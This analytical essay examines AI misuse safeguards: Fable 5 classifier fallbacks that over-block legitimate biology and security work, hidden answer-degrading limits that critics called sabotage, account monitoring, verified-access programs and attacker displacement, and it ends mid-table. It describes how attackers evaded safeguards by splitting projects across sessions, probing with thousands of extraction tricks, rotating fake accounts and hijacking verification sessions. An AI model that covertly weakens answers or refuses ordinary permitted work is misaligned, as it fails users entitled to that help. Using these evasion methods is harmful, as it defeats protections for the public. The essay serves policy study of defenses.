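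Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's first update, describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a vaccine researcher's virology question that falls back is not a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block virology. The researcher still loses the answer, and a cost-benefit analysis has to count that loss. Since serious attackers are rare, honest users probably account for most of the sessions that fell back. Distillation could be an exception, because it often involves thousands of fake accounts.

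Anthropic intended much of this blocking. It sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful, and blocks the ambiguous and harmful ones. As a safety margin, it also blocks the benign requests that look most like ambiguous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, to catch more of the harmful requests that the classifier mistakes for fairly safe ones.

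Each further widening of the margin tends to do less good, because it takes in requests that look safer than the ones before, so it blocks more honest users for every attacker it stops. A company should stop widening the margin when the additional harm prevented no longer justifies blocking the additional users. More capable models justify a wider margin, because each missed attack can do more damage. Anthropic gave this as its reason for widening the cybersecurity margin again with Fable 5.1.

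Anthropic decided to send most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 until it could separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones more precisely. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers and partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus is a harmless carrier for gene therapies, but the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous one. Models of Fable 5's class did better than specialized protein models, without any training for the task.

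The average of under 5% doesn't show how unevenly the blocks affected users. Suppose security and biology work makes up 5% of sessions. If 60% of those sessions fell back and only 1% of others did, the overall rate would be about 4%. Many specialists would find the model unusable, even though most users would hardly notice the safeguards.

The complaints fit this pattern. Varin Khera, a co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, told Mitchell that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often than the published rate, and that mentioning a CVE, the standard label for a publicly known software flaw, was often enough to trigger them. Khera said that professionals lost the model "precisely when their work demands it most". Researchers quoted in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on a French programming site,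 complained that simple code analysis set off the filters. Anthropic warns on its help page that people who do routine cybersecurity work should expect high fallback rates.

Some blocks came before the user had asked for anything technical. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, users reported fallbacks on their first message. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported a problem while using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A disease modeler's project files could plausibly trigger the classifiers regardless of the first message.

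Independent testers also triggered the safeguards often. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, recorded fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Most other testers used the programming interface, where a blocked request got no answer by default. They had to choose between scoring the task as a failure and crediting Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answer.

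### The safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a fourth set of restrictions, which deliberately made answers less useful, without telling the user, when the system detected requests about building frontier AI models, such as designing training infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes criticism from researchers and policy experts, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Within about a day, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the restrictions visible.

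Anthropic had hidden the safeguards to reduce false alarms. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. It said a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives. The company concluded that hiding the safeguards had been "the wrong tradeoff". Its spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

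The 0.03% figure greatly understates how much a hidden safeguard harms legitimate users. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the request or use another model, but without a notice they may build on a weakened answer for days. Hidden safeguards also affect users whose answers are untouched, because they can't tell whether a poor answer is a mistake or was weakened on purpose. If a million users each spent an extra minute checking, they would lose nearly 17,000 hours in total. Making a safeguard visible can therefore be worthwhile even if it leads to more false alarms.

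### The shutdown and the classifier that ended it

The export controls of June 12 harmed honest users more than any classifier had. They made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for about 19 days. A regular user lost as many Fable 5 sessions in that time as they would lose in 380 days at a 5% fallback rate.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could already do what the Amazon report described, the classifier it added before the model's return did little to prevent attacks. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. That makes it less likely that the original safeguards had a serious weakness for the new classifier to fix.

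But the government had to act before anybody had run those tests. Within three days of the launch, it learned that outsiders had gotten past the model's safeguards. By Anthropic's own account, the model could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. Anthropic had also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress in a brief test toward a universal jailbreak. The Amazon technique could have been the first sign of a much wider failure, and governments and developers had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence.

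These are reasonable grounds for restricting a model while experts investigate, but much weaker grounds for keeping an additional classifier after the investigation has found that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The restriction was temporary and gave experts time to learn how serious the problem was, while the classifier flags harmless coding requests for as long as it remains in place. Anthropic announced how often the classifier blocks the technique, but not how many more harmless requests it flags, so outsiders can't work out how much users lost in exchange for the government's consent.

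The extra blocking also confused people about what they were paying for. In a blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the programmer paddo (2026) recalls that users insisted Fable 5 had come back less intelligent. An outside benchmarking company took about a day to show that the model itself was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Three rounds of loosening

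Anthropic made its first large correction on August 7. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help students with biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

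In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. If nearly all of the requests it let through were harmless, roughly 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from the model's September launch, described the improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer triggers on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That could be true even if total biology-related fallbacks fell by much less.

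Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that before the update, the blocking had become a running joke and some sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. The update's effect on security is less clear. Anthropic said the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it didn't disclose whether the share of harmful requests the classifier missed had changed.

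Anthropic's August update may well have slightly raised the share of harmful requests that its classifier misses. A classifier can produce fewer false alarms because it has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or because the company has reduced the safety margin and allowed more borderline requests. Anthropic says the update did both. A smaller margin can make jailbreaks easier, because the classifier already allows requests closer to dangerous ones. To show that the update did not weaken security, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publish both miss rates.

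Fable 5.1, released on September 1, brought a similar change in cybersecurity, and Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a new rule that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Fable 5.1 is still not allowed to write exploits or search for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software is sold. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often don't. A rule like this can help honest users more than a better classifier would, because it allows a whole category of mostly defensive work instead of having each request judged separately.

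This time, Anthropic also reported on missed misuse. Its classifiers flagged essentially all the test examples, which covered every category of harmful cyber activity. Neither Anthropic's own testers nor outside ones found a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic also had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of real cybersecurity sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this defensive work than Fable 5 had, though still more than Opus 5. These results are much better evidence that honest users gained without attackers gaining too, although a test that a classifier passes almost perfectly can't reveal small declines in detection.

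Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

| Update | Reported reduction in blocking | Reported effect on missed misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, August 7 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" triggers on harmful content; no rate |
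| Fable 5.1, September 1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | Flagged essentially all harmful test examples |
| Fable 5.2, November 9 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests | Safeguards as strong as before, according to Anthropic |

These reductions shouldn't be multiplied together because they cover different subjects and kinds of use. All three are also relative. A 60% cut leaves a security engineer who used to hit ten blocks a day with four, and one who used to hit one a week with about one every two and a half weeks. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions is an absolute rate, and the later percentages don't show how it has changed. To weigh false alarms against the harm prevented, a company needs to know how many blocks each type of user hits and how many honest people there are of each type.

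### What the remaining blocks take away

Benchmark scores give one measure of what users still lose. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any difference in their scores should come from the safeguards or from chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards affecting tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

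Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the same test. Fable led it by 8.6 points without the safeguards and by 3.5 points with them. On this benchmark, the safeguards removed more than half of the advantage that would lead someone to choose Fable over Opus. The exact share is uncertain because such scores vary between runs. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points on a related science benchmark. Ordinary programming may trigger the classifiers less often than these tasks do.

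How a product handles a block can matter as much as how often blocks occur. In the Terminal-Bench test, Opus 4.8 took over when the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, so a blocked task could still succeed. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on a task after the same kind of interruption. A company can therefore reduce the harm from false alarms without changing the classifier, by having another model take over blocked tasks.

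paddo also notes that every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. If the same holds in real use, an honest user who triggers a false alarm may get a model that is easier to attack as well as less capable.

Some customers respond to false alarms by leaving. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Losing customers gives Anthropic a financial reason to reduce false alarms. Missed attacks mostly harm people who aren't its customers, so figures on missed misuse are especially useful when a company announces that it is blocking less.

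### Compared with what?

Anthropic defends its crude classifiers mainly by arguing that without them it would have released Fable 5 later, not without safeguards. The blogger thezvi makes the same argument from the user's side in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before, so without Fable 5, users would have used Opus all of the time instead of falling back to it 5% of the time.

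The argument is strong as far as users are concerned. Suppose Anthropic could have launched in June with a crude classifier or in August with a precise one. With the June launch, users get Fable 5 in about 95% of their sessions for two months and Opus in the rest. With the August launch, they get only Opus during those two months. From August on, the two plans are the same. The June launch is worse only for people who lose time to interruptions, and anyone who loses too much can go back to Opus. By this reasoning, the false alarms at launch limited how much users gained from the new model, and only the interruptions were a true loss.

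The argument for releasing a model with an imprecise classifier instead of delaying it depends on the company improving the classifier later, as Anthropic did in biology after 59 days. It also applies only to users. An unreleased model can't help attackers, while a released one helps those who get past its safeguards, so the people a missed attack would harm might have preferred the delay.

The argument also doesn't justify every block after the launch. Once Fable 5 was on sale, the alternative to a proposed classifier was usually the same model without it. The July 1 classifier is a difficult case because the alternative could have been a longer shutdown. If it brought Fable 5 back one day sooner, users gained a day of Fable sessions, which is as many as they would lose over 100 days if the classifier raised the fallback rate by one percentage point. If the government would have lifted the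 controls anyway, users got nothing in return for the extra false alarms.

By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. For users, this is like a fallback rate of 100%, since every session runs on an older model. A better classifier that made a safe release possible a month earlier would give every user an extra month of access to the new model, which could be worth far more than the time the classifier saved by preventing false alarms.

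## What account monitoring and identity checks add

Account monitoring can find misuse in which every request looks harmless, because it examines many exchanges and looks for accounts that seem to belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on eight months of investigations, describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks of April 2026. It advertised the apps as fully human and charged users for messages. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed the charges or the deception.

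Weapons developers hid their work in a similar way. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but it split the project across sessions so that no single session revealed the project's purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for supplier lists, price requests and tender documents. Each document was routine, but the manager used them to get restricted European goods into Russia through other countries.

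Monitoring can also count a customer's failed attempts, which a classifier that judges each request separately cannot do. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, and the lab then ran a larger campaign using the ones that worked. Few honest customers try thousands of ways around the same safeguard, so repeated failures are evidence of misuse.

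### Catching the user instead of the prompt

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a company might not need a model that reliably resists jailbreaks, which nobody then knew how to build. He assumes that an amateur would need hundreds of answers from a model to build a biological weapon. The company has to notice only one of those requests to stop the attacker, provided that it knows who the customer is and can keep that person out afterwards.

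Greenblatt would have an AI company remove most virology and synthetic biology from its main model's training data and sell a separate biology model, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who showed a passport. Several AI monitors, built in different ways, would score each query and answer, and biologists would read the most suspicious. If they found somebody seeking a weapon, the company would ban that person permanently and refer the case to the FBI. It would also permanently ban anyone who tried to jailbreak the model.

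Suppose biologists can read one query in 1,000, and monitors set to flag that many catch only 5% of an attacker's queries. An attacker who needs 100 answers has a 0.95^100, or 0.6%, chance of escaping notice, so the company catches 99.4% of such attackers before they finish. A classifier that only blocked 5% of harmful requests would be nearly worthless, but catching 5% gives strong protection if every catch ends the attacker's access.

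The result depends heavily on how many answers the attacker needs. The company would catch 79% of attackers who need 30 answers, but only 40% of those who need ten. Greenblatt doubts that a few very good answers would help much with a biological weapon, but acknowledges that the disagreement might depend on whether they would.

The calculation also assumes that each query is a separate chance to catch the attacker. But a monitor might catch 5% of harmful queries because it always catches one attacker in 20 and never catches the rest, who have found a reliable way to disguise their queries. It would then stop 5% of attackers instead of 99.4%. Using several different monitors makes a reliable disguise harder to find, and banning people for trying makes it risky to look for one. Greenblatt proposes testing the system with a team of biologists and language-model experts. The team should almost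 certainly get caught if it tries to ask roughly 50 varied weapons questions.

Even with a miss rate of 0.6%, about one attacker would probably succeed if 200 tried. Greenblatt suggests that if more than three FBI investigations were open at once, the company should close the biology model or greatly strengthen its monitoring.

### From a flag to a ban

In a case from May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every related exchange. The proposed research aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Staff still opened an investigation after noticing that researchers who appeared to be civilians planned to do the work at a military institute. They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic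 doesn't offer its models. The platform used American servers to hide its location and sent its traffic through a service that kept no record of the content.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and other AI labs what it had found. The block on its own would have stopped only one grant application, but it led Anthropic to a network of users. However, the operator regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

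A ban is more effective when a new account is hard to get. Suppose an attacker needs 180 answers and gets 20 before each ban. The attacker then needs nine accounts and must replace a banned one eight times. If each replacement takes two days, the bans delay the attacker by 16 days. If an identity check raises the replacement time to two weeks, the delay is 112 days, and more attackers will give up. The check therefore makes monitoring more valuable, even if it never exposes an attacker by itself.

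Stolen credentials weaken both account monitoring and identity checks. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Criminals search apps and published code for keys that customers have exposed by accident. One activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic.

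### When a ban comes too late

Flagging an account doesn't stop an attacker until someone acts on the flag. Suppose reviewers take three days to ban a flagged account, and the attacker keeps asking questions in the meantime. In Greenblatt's figures, the attacker needs 100 answers and each has a 5% chance of being flagged, so the company has to flag the attacker at least three days before the 100th answer.

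| Questions per day | Questions asked during the review | Flag must come within the first | Attackers stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 70 questions | 97% |
| 20 | 60 | 40 questions | 87% |
| 30 | 90 | 10 questions | 40% |
| 50 | 150 | (too late from the start) | 0% |

Greenblatt proposes pausing an account while its flagged queries wait for review. That would restore most of the protection, but also lock out honest users flagged by mistake.

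Some real cases took only hours, so a three-day review would have been too slow. A customer of an unauthorized reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, took roughly three hours to turn one stolen developer token into full control of a company's cloud systems. Greenblatt had expected cybercrime to be easier to contain than biological attacks, because AI would mainly make hacking labor cheaper and serious damage might take 100,000 queries. But automated agents can now make a great many queries in an afternoon, which leaves human reviewers much less time than that reasoning implies.

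But monitoring can still limit repeated misuse. The same hackers used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and a ban in the first week could have stopped much of that. The dating apps reached an average of nearly 1,800 people a day, so acting one day sooner might have spared many people. Monitoring also works well against distillation, because a competitor gains little from any one answer and needs millions. It does little against someone who needs only one piece of exploit code.

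### What companies have caught

The September report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. It also describes Chinese-speaking operators, two of them university students, who targeted about 50 organizations. Five other cases involve biology, and Anthropic knew of no earlier case in which a company had publicly described possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

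In one of these cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers had kept the work on its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that those models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins. The biology classifier let most of their work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these were experts studying new compounds. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. That instruction is much more significant when read with the rest of the account's activity than in a single request.

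Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that monitoring reveals things a classifier can't, but they don't show that monitoring has prevented an attack.

OpenAI's cases have the same limitation. Its latest misuse report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America, and much of what it published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Banning the operators from ChatGPT left that part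 of the campaign intact. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns whose posts mostly got little or no engagement, so banning the operators behind them may have prevented almost nothing.

Total numbers of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The latest increase doesn't mean misuse doubled, because the newest figures come with a longer list of grounds for a ban, which now includes using Claude from an unsupported country.

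One organization can also account for thousands of bans. The Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI tied more than 15,000 accounts to one distillation campaign. In contrast, Anthropic's study of hackers' techniques covered 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, or about one for every 2,500 accounts Anthropic banned in 2025. The study left out cyber bans that lacked enough detail to assess.

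A rising number of bans could mean that monitoring has improved, that there are more attackers, or that the same attackers keep coming back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), for example, describes a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. Estimating the harm prevented would require knowing how much useful help each attacker got before the ban, how soon they returned, and what they would have done without the model.

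### The Tumbler Ridge account

A ban that counts as a success in such totals can still be part of a failure. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police but decided the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company banned the account. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself, DW reports. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

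OpenAI's detection system flagged Van Rootselaar's account eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the company failed in deciding how to respond. Its rule for going beyond a ban required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as the Canadian radio site Seek Your Sounds reports, and the company saw no such risk. The ban also didn't keep Van Rootselaar out. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered her second account only after police had announced her name.

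OpenAI has since changed its rules. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026), the company believes it would have referred the messages to police under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting, since the police might have had no grounds to act.

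OpenAI justified its caution by saying that over-enforcement can distress people, for example when police arrive at a user's home. A rough calculation still suggests that requiring imminent danger is too strict. If each life is valued at $10 million, eight deaths are a loss of $80 million. If reporting a real attacker to the police had a 10% chance of preventing the deaths, the report would be worth $8 million. If a mistaken report costs $10,000 in police time and distress, reporting is worthwhile when more than about one in 800 reported accounts belongs to a real attacker. These figures are illustrative, and they leave out people who might stop seeking help with violent thoughts for fear of a police visit. That harm would grow with every mistaken report that became public.

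### What monitoring costs

Monitoring requires records. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic on Mythos-class models, the group that includes Fable, and uses it to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find the causes of false positives. It promises not to train models on these records, logs every time a person looks at them, and deletes them on schedule in almost all cases, but customers still have to trust its staff and its security. Exemptions from data retention also leave a gap that attackers use. After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data.

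Keeping records for thirty days may also be too short for slow projects. If safeguards make a weapons project take 150 days, reviewers can see at most a fifth of it at a time, unless earlier flags remain on file. Keeping records longer would let reviewers see more, but more private conversations would be exposed if somebody stole the data.

Human review gets expensive as the number of queries grows. If a biology service gets a million queries a day and reviewers spend ten minutes on one in every 1,000, it needs about 21 full-time biologists. A general chatbot with a billion queries a day would need about 21,000 reviewers at the same rate. Greenblatt therefore suggests reading perhaps one query in 10,000 on a company's main model and relying more on cheap automated checks.

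Wrongful bans are hard to count. In the second half of 2025, 52,000 users appealed against an Anthropic ban, and 1,700 (3.3%) won. If the same share of all 1.45 million bans were mistaken, about 47,000 people would have lost their accounts unfairly. The true share could be lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or higher, if Anthropic wrongly rejected some appeals. A mistaken ban usually harms the user far more than a blocked request, because it takes away every use of the model.

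### Who gets verified access

Monitoring is meant to catch customers who misuse a model, while verified access aims to identify legitimate customers so that their safeguards can be loosened. Anthropic argues that the toxin cases show why verified access is necessary, since a classifier can't tell a drug developer from a weapons program when both ask the same dual-use question. It concludes that trusted-user programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. Anthropic sells access through such programs, but its argument doesn't depend on that, because even a better classifier can't recover information that isn't in the request.

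Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's two programs as of November 2026. OpenAI's cyber program has two levels.

| Program | Who can join | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams at vetted organizations | Advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists at vetted organizations | Advanced biology capabilities |
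| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified security workers | Working exploits for known flaws, but no attacks on live websites |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group under stronger verification | More permissive help, including the attack on a live website in OpenAI's test |

Anthropic doesn't publish detailed criteria on that page, so an applicant can't tell how small or informal an organization may be. When Anthropic announced its biology program in June, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for members and leave the cybersecurity ones in place. Keeping the fields separate limits the damage if Anthropic admits the wrong person.

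Most users would gain little from verification. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, with its safeguards on, scored 74.6%. Verification mainly helps people whose daily work sets off the classifiers.

### What airport prescreening suggests

Verified access can give reviewers more time for the remaining flags, just as PreCheck's lighter screening of low-risk travelers gives screeners more time for everyone else. In the earlier example with ten attackers and 10,000 false alarms, about one flag in 1,000 was correct. If verification removed 80% of the false alarms, about one in 200 would be correct, and reviewers could spend five times as long on each remaining flag.

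Attackers who obtain verified access can easily cancel this gain. Suppose 2% of attempts at misuse get through the ordinary safeguards. The company moves honest specialists into a separate program and tightens the ordinary safeguards until only 1% of attempts get through, but half of the attempts by verified attackers succeed. Total risk then falls only if fewer than about 2% of attackers get verified. If 5% do, the share of attempts that succeed rises to about 3.5%. If the company doesn't tighten the ordinary safeguards, every attacker it verifies by mistake adds to the risk. RAND's condition for trusted-traveler programs, that the agency use the savings to screen others better, applies here too.

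In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (2006), Susan Martonosi and Arnold Barnett used a simple mathematical model to compare better prescreening with better screening for everyone. They found that improving the basic screening might reduce the chance of an attack more than improving the selection of high-risk passengers, since selecting the right passenger does little good if the search then misses the bomb.

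To see why, suppose that an ordinary search finds 30% of bombs and a close search finds 50%. If prescreening sends half of all attackers to the close search, the airport catches 40% of attackers. If better prescreening sends 90% of them, the airport catches 48%. If the ordinary search becomes as good as the close one, the airport catches 50%, even if prescreening never improves.

For AI models, the basic screening is the set of safeguards on the version anyone can use. An attacker whom Anthropic turns away from Mythos can still open a Fable account, so better vetting can't make up for weak safeguards on Fable. Verified users also need some basic screening, and monitoring is the natural choice because it doesn't interrupt their work. However, eligible customers in the cyber program who already have a zero-retention agreement can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic's customer-hosted monitoring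 is available. If someone stole one of those customers' keys, Anthropic would have fewer records to help it detect the theft.

### Attackers who pass and researchers who can't

Anthropic reports that some criminal groups already look for restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs. One Russian-speaking hacker attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The same hacker had a method for defeating identity checks on other services. Victims landed on a copy of a verification site that passed everything they entered to the real site. Once they had completed the genuine check, the hacker took over the verified session.

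Professional credentials aren't proof of good intentions either. A hacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same hacker had broken into and extorted. An independent security researcher might offer just such a history of paid bug reports as evidence of honest work.

In biology, vetting may fail even when applicants answer honestly. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Those who did could have passed an identity check and honestly described their work as legitimate. Vetting therefore has to cover the institution and what it does with the results, which takes much more work than checking a person's identity.

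Stricter vetting excludes more honest people. A student or a self-employed bug hunter may have no organization to vouch for them, and a small lab may lack the staff to complete an application. Regional restrictions exclude people regardless of what they work on. The researcher who built the venom database had the stated goal of developing painkillers and antidepressants, and Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions. A hospital scientist in the same country who did no dangerous work would have broken the same rule by using Claude.

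## Whether blocked attackers go elsewhere

A company can count the attackers it stops, but it usually can't see where they go next. Suppose 100 people a year get harmful help from a model, and a new classifier stops 40 of them, so misuse falls by 40% in the company's records. If 30 of those 40 get the same help from a rival's model, the classifier has kept only ten people from getting help, and anyone who judged it by the company's records would overstate its benefit fourfold.

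This is displacement, the term s in the earlier formula. The formula assumed that a blocked attacker finds either equally good help or none, but many will find help that is worse. Suppose a share w of blocked attackers move to another model, which raises the chance of harm by v where the first model would have raised it by u. Then

s = w × v/u

If three-quarters of blocked attackers switch to another model that is 60% as useful to them, s is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, so the layer keeps 55% of the value it would have if nobody switched. The best evidence on how many attackers switch comes from airports, while tests of AI models mostly measure how useful the alternatives are.

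### Hijackers and metal detectors

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and the economist William Landes found that hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined what the hijackers did instead. They used quarterly data on attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988, separated by type of attack. Their statistical model allowed the number of attacks of each type to depend on earlier numbers of every type, and they estimated how each series changed when governments introduced a new policy. Studying the series together can show whether one kind of attack rises as another falls, which a study of hijackings alone would miss.

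After the metal detectors arrived, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but Enders and Sandler found that kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found a one-to-one substitution into other complex attacks such as kidnappings.

Even if a kidnapping replaced every hijacking that metal detectors prevented, the detectors could still have reduced total harm, because a hijacking can endanger hundreds of people and a kidnapping usually threatens one or a few. If the average hijacking did $50 million of harm and the average kidnapping $5 million, this substitution would cancel only a tenth of the benefit. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four policies from 1973 to 1986 and judged metal detectors more successful than embassy security, tougher American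 laws and the US air strike on Libya. They also found that international agreements against terrorism had no discernible effect (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, 1990).

Attackers can also switch to more harmful attacks. Sandler told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that when terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents, but the harm to people was greater. In the formula, v was larger than u, so s could exceed 100% and the protection could do net harm.

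The one-to-one figure applies to transnational terrorists, who had several ways to advance their cause. Many American hijackers of the period wanted to get to Cuba, and kidnapping someone would not have got them there. Likewise, a safeguard on an AI model may permanently stop someone who acts on impulse but only divert an organized group. But switching is much easier with AI models, because someone refused by one model can paste the same question into another, whereas a terrorist who gives up hijacking for kidnapping has to plan a different crime.

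### How much protection the next model has

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, measured how unevenly companies protect their models. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, it assembled 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran all 1,500 against four leading models, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It started with a small sample of requests and tested the attacks that did well on larger samples. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five areas.

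| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
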